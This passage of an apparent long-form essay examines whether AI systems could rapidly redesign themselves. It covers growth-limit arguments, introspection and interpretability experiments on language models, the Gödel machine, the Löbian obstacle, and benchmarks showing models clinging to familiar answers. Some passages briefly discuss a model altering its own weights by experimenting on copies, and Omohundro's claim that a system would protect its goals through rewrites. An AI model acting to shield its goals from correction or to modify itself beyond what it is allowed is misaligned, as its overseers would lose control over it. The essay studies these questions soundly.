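In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that self-improvement would then quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take extraordinary growth. At 2 percent a year it would take almost 350 years, and if intelligence doubled every two years it would take 20. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need correspondingly strong evidence, since fast growth often levels off. In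 1960, a famous model of world population implied an infinite number of people by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

The main reason to expect levelling off is that researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18, and only a huge increase in labour and capital kept the doublings going. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. Even a small increase in difficulty compounds.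 If each improvement takes 10 percent more effort than the one before, the fiftieth takes more than 100 times as much as the first.

Other limits are physical. New machines need energy, mines and factories, and thinking alone won't make these thousands of times more efficient overnight. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad also points out that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

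Thorstad then examines two philosophical defences of explosive growth. In one, David Chalmers assumes that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, cannot show that the pattern will last. He adds that the ability to design computers is different from intelligence, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design one.

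Bostrom's defence uses a formula:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If the system does its own design work, optimisation power equals its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, *I* then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate becomes *I* × *I*, and a system that starts at 1 reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinity at time 1. Bostrom supports falling recalcitrance by arguing that capacity doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, as the 18-fold figure shows, and that capacity is not intelligence.

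One reply to these objections is that a self-improving machine also adds to the research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times, while the research effort behind each doubling itself doubled about four times. If machines had done that research, they could have kept up the pace by doubling their research output once for every five doublings of chip capacity. Nobody knows whether research output would rise that fast with computing power. Linear gains are also hard to interpret because they can be larger than they sound. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds of winning.

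AI researchers are divided on the question. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer was 41 to 60 percent, as in earlier rounds since 2016. Thorstad's case also applies mainly to growth over many orders of magnitude. A machine would need only a few improvements to remove one of its bad habits, and Thorstad grants that the first improvements to a new technology may come quickly.

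### Knowledge or design

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection when he debated rapid self-improvement with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

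The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext (the linked text of today's web). The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had understood the key ideas years before others but had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

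Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds in a later post, *Debating Yudkowsky*. He predicted that superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and that new architecture (the general design of the mind) will add little. If he is right, a machine that redesigned itself would change the less important part. Many ruts also come from what a mind knows. The Candidate Masters missed the short win because they knew the smothered mate, and stronger players, who knew more chess, were less likely to miss it.

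Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's case differed in how quickly a competitor could use its output in its next round of work. He considered Engelbart's tools only weak self-improvement, since they did not change the team's brains. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of an advantage here than teams of people with tools.

Later developments partly support each side. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom whose predictions were better*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter reads Hanson as having implied that deep learning (training large neural networks) could not work because each skill would need its own engineering. The commenter points to Hanson's admiration for Cyc, Lenat's project to build a large body of structured knowledge. Contrary to that expectation, language models learned many skills by one general method. But they also needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, both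 of which Hanson had stressed. A machine may therefore acquire knowledge much faster than he expected without getting much of it by redesigning itself.

### What people can do with a computer

Both claims compare the machine with an unaided person, but people rarely work unaided, and they can use tools to get around the limits of their brains without changing the brains themselves. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and 20 moves are enough to solve any of them. Nobody can reliably find such a short solution in their head. Computer scientists found a way after about 30 years of working on the mathematics of the cube, writing new programs and running them on a cluster of computers. Raw speed would not have been enough, since a program checking a billion positions a second would take more than 1,300 years to go through them all.

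The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that pairing people with computers might be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building an artificial mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. On this argument, a fair contest would set the self-modifying machine against a team of people who have fast computers and criticise one another's ideas. The machine's lead in how many outcomes it can consider would shrink, because the team could run simulations too.

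The members of such a team still think at human speed, so by Amdahl's law their share of the work limits what faster computers can add. Machines might also be better at teamwork. According to a summary of Sotala's survey published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), they could communicate more quickly and precisely than people do in ordinary language, might cooperate without self-interest getting in the way, and could copy a trained colleague instead of spending decades educating one. According to the same summary, however, self-interest might not disappear, since it could be useful to any intelligent machine, and an advantage over people does not necessarily produce repeated self-improvement.

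### A fast dog

In 1993, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more. In drawing this distinction, Vinge asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" People often report this as a remark that a dog's mind running very fast is still a dog's mind. Vinge added in brackets that a dog's mind might produce something different if someone cleverly rewired it first and then ran it at high speed. A shorter version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits this addition. With the addition, Vinge's point counts against speed alone and leaves open the possibility that redesign would help.

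Vinge thought that machines running simulations much faster than people can would bring a change as radical as the one that separated people from the lower animals. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, whereas people can try out "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. But that earlier change involved more than speed, because imagining an outcome is something natural selection cannot do at all.

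In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, which adds only computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He remarks that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If a thinker and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes from the thinker's point of view. If only the thinker speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation and should make better decisions. But it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to what it can do with that information.

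Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that more intelligence cannot improve. Chess has one too, although finding it would take an impossible amount of computing. If the world is like this and people are already near the limit, machines could differ from them only in speed and available information. Hutter doubts that people are near the limit but cannot rule it out.

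Hall's idea of universality suggests that the comparison with dogs may not apply to people. A dog can learn only so much, however long it has. If human intelligence has no such limit, people could in principle learn anything a machine could, and the machine would differ from them only in quantity. Speed would then be a large advantage. Hall estimates that a machine running at 1,000 times human speed could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A thousand years of human life did produce modern science, but that took a great many people who disagreed with one another.

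## Can a system understand itself well enough to redesign itself?

The case for redesign assumes that a machine could inspect itself and choose a sensible change. To do that, it would need access to its own code and weights, an understanding of what they do, and knowledge of which changes would help. Access is easy for software, but understanding is hard, and a system that understood itself could still choose the wrong change.

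Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that human programmers already have their own source code, in the form of DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Language models are in a similar position. Anyone can download the roughly 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but a single weight means nothing on its own, and nobody can yet say what most of them do together. The running model receives text, not its weights, so it would need a tool to open the file, and it would then face the same numbers as a human researcher.

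Choosing which change to make is also hard. Yampolskiy argues that every change trades a gain in one area for a loss in another, and asks how anyone would rank two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Not every change involves such a trade, since a program that gives the same answers in half the time is better. But a general-purpose mind has no single score, and Yampolskiy adds that nobody has worked out how a system could test for intelligence above its own level.

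An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, avoids most of these difficulties. It can read and understand its own code well enough to transform it, and it has a clear measure of success. But running faster doesn't give it new optimisation techniques, so the gains run out. In Yampolskiy's illustration, applying such a program to itself might make it 20 percent faster the first time, 3 percent faster the second, and no faster after a few more rounds.

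### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Researchers can now check some of a model's statements about itself against what happens inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, took to add 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits and established that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

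When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but developed a separate way of doing them during training. A system that tried to improve its arithmetic by following its own description would look for a carrying step it doesn't use.

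Other models also use unfamiliar methods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module inside Llama 3.1 8B that manipulates numbers represented as positions on circles. These are single cases, so they show that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not how often it is.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Models learn from text full of people describing their minds, so a model could describe its own states convincingly without observing them. Conversation alone therefore can't show whether a model ever observes its own states. To address this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a thought with known content in a model. Anthropic published the results in October 2025, with a summary called *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

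Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, which rules out a model that infers its state by rereading its own words. The model must also register that it is in that state. If a researcher stimulates the part of a network that produces the word "love" and the model then says it is thinking about love, the stimulation may have produced the word without the model registering any such state.

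The experiment went as follows:

1. Lindsey asked a Claude model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and recorded the pattern of activity inside the network just before it answered.
2. He subtracted the average pattern for other words, which left a pattern representing that concept.
3. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While it answered, he added the concept's pattern to the network's activity.
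4. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best place and strength. None of the released models claimed to detect a pattern in 100 trials with no injection. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the successes.

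Most trials still failed. In one trial with "ocean" planted, the model denied having any injected thought and then remarked on how calm the ocean was. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. A system searching for its own faults would usually have nobody to tell it what kind of thing to look for either.

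Two later studies repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The ranges in the table cover different injection points in the network.

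| Model | Reported a planted thought | Reported it and named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its habit of refusing removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

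Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10 percent, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The successes are real but modest, and much of the disagreement is about what they consist of.

Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, whatever the researchers had planted. Its other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. If the model had partial access to the planted concept, its mistakes should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald also inserted each concept's name before the question, as if the model had said it. This helped the model name the concept much more than notice the injection, which suggests that naming and noticing use separate mechanisms.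 They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened inside them and then make up what it was.

Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many injection points, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a point where the effect held up well, a strong injection led it to say that it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of coherent answers, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 percent. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some introspection remains after accounting for these biases.

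Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma and found one group of network parts that responds to many kinds of disturbance and another that pushes the answer toward "no" by default. A strong enough disturbance activates the first group, which then suppresses the second. Separate, later parts of the network are mostly responsible for naming the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account.

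The ability also depends heavily on training. Before Gemma learned to behave as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues studied snapshots of another model from each stage of its training and found that the ability first appeared when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. They also strengthened the ability by adding one small trained adjustment to the network. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, without increasing false alarms. Much of what limits a model's introspection today seems changeable, and a self-modifying system could in principle make the same kind of change.

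None of these experiments tested whether a model could find a bad habit of its own. The mechanism Macar and colleagues found responds to a disturbance, something that doesn't fit the context. A mental rut is a system's normal way of working, so such a detector would probably miss it.

### What reaches words and what doesn't

The planted thoughts raise the broader question of how much of its own processing a model could report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to measure this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand passages of text, makes the model more likely to say that word later. They call the activity made up of a few of these patterns at a time the J-space.

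Researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was strong in the J-space. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. To test whether the J-space was special, they split the network's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part, even though the inside part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the representation. Across the network as a whole, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activity.

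That 10 percent measures activity, so it doesn't mean that a model can report a tenth of what it does. But the split between the part of a model that reports and the part that does the work also shows up in behaviour. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The chess players showed a similar split.

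Some of what a model normally can't report becomes reportable when someone asks about it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in the past tense, it used the right tense, but the word "past" did not appear in its J-space. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. A good question can therefore make an automatic process reportable, but someone has to think of the question first.

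Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced the main findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory of this kind and regards the J-space as a rough approximation to it that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. He also stresses that the method shows which quantities a model is using but little about how the model computes them.

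This limit matters for redesign. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, nine and then seven appeared in its J-space. A model with access to its J-space could correctly report those steps without knowing how it got from one to the other. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that people can introspect on slow, step-by-step reasoning but often invent explanations for the rest. They cite the addition example as a sign that language models may do the same. On this evidence, language models introspect no better than people do.

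### The Gödel machine

A different tradition avoids introspection. It imagines a program whose code is already written in a form that logic can handle, and which changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is worthwhile. The best-known design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works like this:

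1. The machine runs a program that does its ordinary work and earns rewards for it.
2. It also stores a list of axioms, statements in formal logic that it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings, and its goal, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
3. A proof searcher, which is part of the same program, uses some of the machine's time to go through possible proofs. It is looking for a rewrite of the code together with a proof that making this rewrite now leads to more expected reward than continuing to search.
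4. When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the rewrite. The new code can replace anything in the old, including the proof searcher. Until then, the code stays as it is.

The comparison in the third step is strict, because "continuing to search" includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available by its own axioms. Unlike natural selection, the machine doesn't have to improve by small steps. It can switch directly to a completely different design if its axioms allow a proof that the new design is better. In theory, this is the closest anyone has come to designing the self-redesigning machine of the popular claim.

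In practice, a Gödel machine would have too many possible proofs to search. If each line of a proof allowed only ten choices, there would be 10²⁰ candidate proofs of 20 lines, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them. A proof about a real program would be far longer. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with other methods that are certain to find a better program if one exists but that no real computer could carry out. Schmidhuber's design lets the machine improve its proof searcher, but the machine must use the slow searcher to find the first proof.

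The axioms are an even bigger problem. To prove that a rewrite will earn more reward, the machine needs axioms that accurately describe its environment. These exist for chess or sorting a list, but nobody has them for writing a good report or running a laboratory. Engineers learned that larger language models could write computer programs by training and testing them, whereas a Gödel machine would have rejected the idea for lack of proof. Gödel showed that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, so the machine would also miss some good rewrites however long it searched. Later systems named after the Gödel machine replaced the proofs with tests.

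### Why a prover cannot simply trust its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem in 2013, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is good, and it is considering building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Because the successor is cleverer, the parent cannot check its future actions one by one. It has to rely on the general principle that any action the successor proves to be good is good.

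Logicians write □S for "there is a proof of S from these axioms". The parent needs to prove □S → S, meaning "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", for every statement S that the successor might act on. This looks harmless, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. If a set of axioms proves □S → S, then it already proves S. The reasoning is short:

1. Suppose the axioms prove □S → S.
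2. Add the assumption that S is false. The enlarged set now proves that S has no proof from the original axioms, because if it had one, S would be true.
3. To say that S has no proof is the same as saying that the enlarged set contains no contradiction. (If assuming that S is false led to a contradiction, that would be a proof of S.) So the enlarged set proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So the enlarged set is inconsistent.
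5. Assuming that S is false therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that the original axioms prove S.

The parent can therefore prove □S → S only where it can already prove S, which would mean checking the successor's every action. If it could prove □S → S for all statements, it could also prove "1 = 2". Yampolskiy sums up the result by saying that a mathematical system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

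The simplest of several proposed ways around this is to give the successor weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation is then weaker than the last, so a machine that starts with a hundred levels of strength can rebuild itself this way at most a hundred times.

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and others showed that a system can hold accurate beliefs about its own degrees of belief if it allows a tiny margin of error. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps improving them. They proved that the procedure comes to trust its own later judgements, which is close to what the parent needs, but it is much too slow to use.

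Loosening the rules of trust can also create a new problem, which Yampolskiy describes as the "procrastination paradox". If a machine concludes that making a useful change later would be as good as making it now, it can put the change off forever.

The Löbian obstacle applies to machines that act only on proof. Engineers often replace working systems with successors they have tested but not proved correct, and a self-modifying machine could do the same, but it would have no guarantee that its successor was correct. The missing guarantee matters most to Omohundro's argument that a system would protect its goals while rewriting everything else, because a machine that relies on tests may not discover until too late that a rewrite has changed its goals.

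### Predicting oneself

No method can predict what every program will do faster than the program itself runs. This limits a machine that tries to avoid both proofs and tests by working out in advance how a new version of itself would behave. Suppose a predictor could take any program with a yes-or-no output and give its answer before the program finished. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself, waits for the prediction and gives the opposite answer. If the predictor finished, its prediction would be wrong, and if it never finished, it would make no prediction. Either way it would fail on this program, so a predictor that works for every program cannot exist.

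Yampolskiy gives a more everyday version, that an agent can't predict what it will think without thinking it first. He adds that a system would need all its memory to hold a complete model of itself, leaving no room to write down the result. He also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general test can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given interesting property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent.

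These results concern predicting every program in every detail. Without following its steps, anyone can predict that a sorting program will put a list of a million names in order. Yampolskiy grants that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to programs that somebody has designed for a purpose. The memory problem disappears if the system runs a copy of itself on a second computer. The copy may be no faster than the original, but it can be tested where its mistakes do no harm. A rough model is also often enough, just as people can know they get careless when tired without being able to predict each slip.

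Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that can't solve a problem could rewrite itself into one that can, then the original could solve the problem by first rewriting itself, which is a contradiction. The argument is sound if "can solve" means "could solve with unlimited time". But a program that takes a century to solve a problem could still make itself more useful by writing a version that takes a minute.

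Yampolskiy credits Matt Mahoney with a related result, which limits how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself in isolation. Anyone could specify the millionth version by giving the original program and the number 1,000,000, so the millionth version contains at most a few digits more information than the first. This result is also weaker than it seems, because a program can become much more skilled without gaining much information. AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go came from the rules of the game, a learning procedure and a great deal of computing, all of which people could describe briefly. The result is a stronger objection where skill depends on facts about the world, because a machine shut off from the world can't get those by thinking about itself.

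### How much understanding is enough

The experiments and theorems leave a lot of room for partial understanding. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' account of the J-space implied that a model's silent reasoning runs through things it might say later. They therefore trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without training it to act on them. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the new patterns from its J-space. They had changed a general habit using a rough picture of a small part of the network. *LLMs are not the black box you were promised*, a blog post, likewise argues that taking apart a model's hidden methods can help people design better learning algorithms.

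People made those changes, but a capable model could use the same tools. It could experiment on a copy of itself, exchanging one pattern for another and watching what happened. Nanda notes that the J-space method needs little computing and seems to work with as few as ten short texts. Dehaene and Naccache write that exchanging the contents of a mind in this way remains a dream for neuroscientists. The machine's clearest advantage over people is that it is easy to copy, open up and alter, even though its reports about itself are at least as unreliable as ours.

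Some changes need even less understanding. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews many methods by which a model adjusts some of its own weights or other settings while in use, guided by a signal such as how confident it is in its answers or whether a tool reports an error. These methods don't require the model to know what the altered weights do.

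Yampolskiy raises two difficulties for a system that keeps modifying itself this way for long. Its complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand itself, so a machine that began with a complete grasp of its own workings could lose it as it improved. Working on one part at a time would help, as it does for human engineers, few of whom understand the whole of any large program. The second difficulty is harder to avoid. Errors that do no harm at first are hard to notice and can accumulate from one version to the next. Eventually they may affect the system's judgement of which new version is better, and a machine that has relied on trial and error instead of understanding would have no other way to catch them.

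## Do machines get stuck in ruts of their own?

People who argue for redesign often assume that a machine starts out free of mental ruts, or at least of human ones. Researchers can test this on current systems by borrowing Luchins's method. They take a famous problem, change one condition so that the famous answer becomes wrong, and count how often a system still gives it.

### Old answers to new questions

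An early study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort clues into groups despite misleading overlaps. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's work, using 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered versions of ten classic puzzles. In one classic, the solver must work out how many rabbits there will be if every pair keeps breeding. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, treated them as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual growing series. Another problem included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the model treated this as a typing error.

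The study compared seven ordinary models with versions that reason at length, and collected 16 answers to each question. The table gives results for five of the pairs. It counts only attempts whose early reasoning correctly included the changed condition, so a wrong answer means that the model later dropped it.

| Ordinary model → version with long reasoning | Altered puzzles solved | Altered competition maths solved |
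|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 74% → 38% | 46% → 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 66% → 52% | 55% → 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 80% → 66% | 58% → 57% |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 64% → 56% | 38% → 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 70% → 69% | 59% → 50% |

The margins of error are about 3 to 8 points, so several of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Still, long reasoning rarely helped and sometimes did a lot of harm. To see how, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with worked solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up while fewer than about 40 percent of the paragraphs resembled the solution to the original problem, and collapsed beyond that. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the resemblance grew as the reasoning went on. The Candidate Masters' chess analysis went wrong in a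 similar way.

One objection is that an odd word in a famous problem usually is a typing error, so correcting it is sensible. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no errors and that it should follow the conditions as written. The best of three such hints raised its score on the altered competition problems from 33 to 45 percent, compared with 75 percent on the originals, so suspicion of typing errors explains only part of the gap. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score further, to 54 percent, but lowered the score on the originals to 31 percent, because the model needed the longer reasoning to solve them.

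These models are more than a year old. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick to find. The models solved 84.9 percent of the real riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, and nine in ten of their mistakes on the altered riddles came from inventing a trick. The 100 people tested solved 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones.

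The comparison doesn't clearly show that people are more flexible than models, because Fascendini and colleagues discarded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably met most of the riddles in training. The people therefore resembled Luchins's control group, which had no practised rule to get stuck on. A comparison among riddles is more useful. The researchers tested how well a model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40 percent and asking it to continue word for word. Models tended to score higher on the real versions of riddles they had memorised better, but lower on the altered versions, and practice has the same two effects on people.

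Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal answers on most of the altered riddles, while every other model kept inventing tricks in more than a third of them. All nine models ran with extended reasoning off. On the benchmark *BrainBench* (2026), accuracy on questions that exploit a default assumption averaged 51.7 percent, ranging from 7 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning on. So longer reasoning may now help more than it did in 2025. Nobody has yet repeated these tests on models released since the spring of 2026.

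The older pattern is consistent, though mixed results on newer models make it harder to interpret. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but clearly worse than people on the variants. Prompts that asked for structured thinking narrowed the gap but did not close it.

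The effect has more serious consequences in medicine. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The two stories in a pair share most of their symptoms, but in the second the decisive evidence points to a different disease. GPT-5 diagnosed 54 percent of the first stories correctly, and it repeated that diagnosis for the second story in 52 percent of those pairs. The repeat rate was 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors examined a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96 percent, but no doctors took the test, so the results don't show whether people would do better.

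Chen and colleagues argue that bigger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more easily trapped, but their figures support this only weakly. Among the three Qwen3 models, the smallest repeated its diagnosis in 54 percent of cases and the two larger ones in 43 percent. A safer conclusion is that size alone does not remove the problem.

They also tested changes to the scaffold around Qwen3-32B. Two scaffolds in which several agents running on the same model debated or pooled their answers left the rate at 40 and 42 percent, and made the model worse at the ordinary cases. A third scaffold made the model list the patient's findings neutrally before naming a disease, look up evidence that separates the candidates, and count expected symptoms that were missing. This procedure, which people had to design, brought the rate down to 34 percent when combined with a store of worked cases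 from training.

### Many answers, one idea

A model in a rut gives similar answers to a question that has many possible answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 answers each to requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They scored the similarity of pairs of answers, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Over 100 open-ended requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

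Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers exaggerate how alike the answers are. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format, which raises their similarity score even if their ideas differ. The researchers measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

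Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the question about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this famous example overstates how similar the models' answers are in general. A larger problem is that nobody knows how often people would choose a river, a metaphor at least as old as Heraclitus. The researchers began collecting human answers but decided not to use them because they suspected that most had come from language models.

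Training can narrow a model's answers in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text that people wrote, so it picks up whichever phrases and ideas are most common there. On its own this would give it roughly the human spread of ideas, with the river as common as people make it. In the second stage, raters compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to score answers as the raters would, and further training pushes the language model toward high scores. In the idealised mathematics of this stage, the chance of an answer changes like this:

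new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

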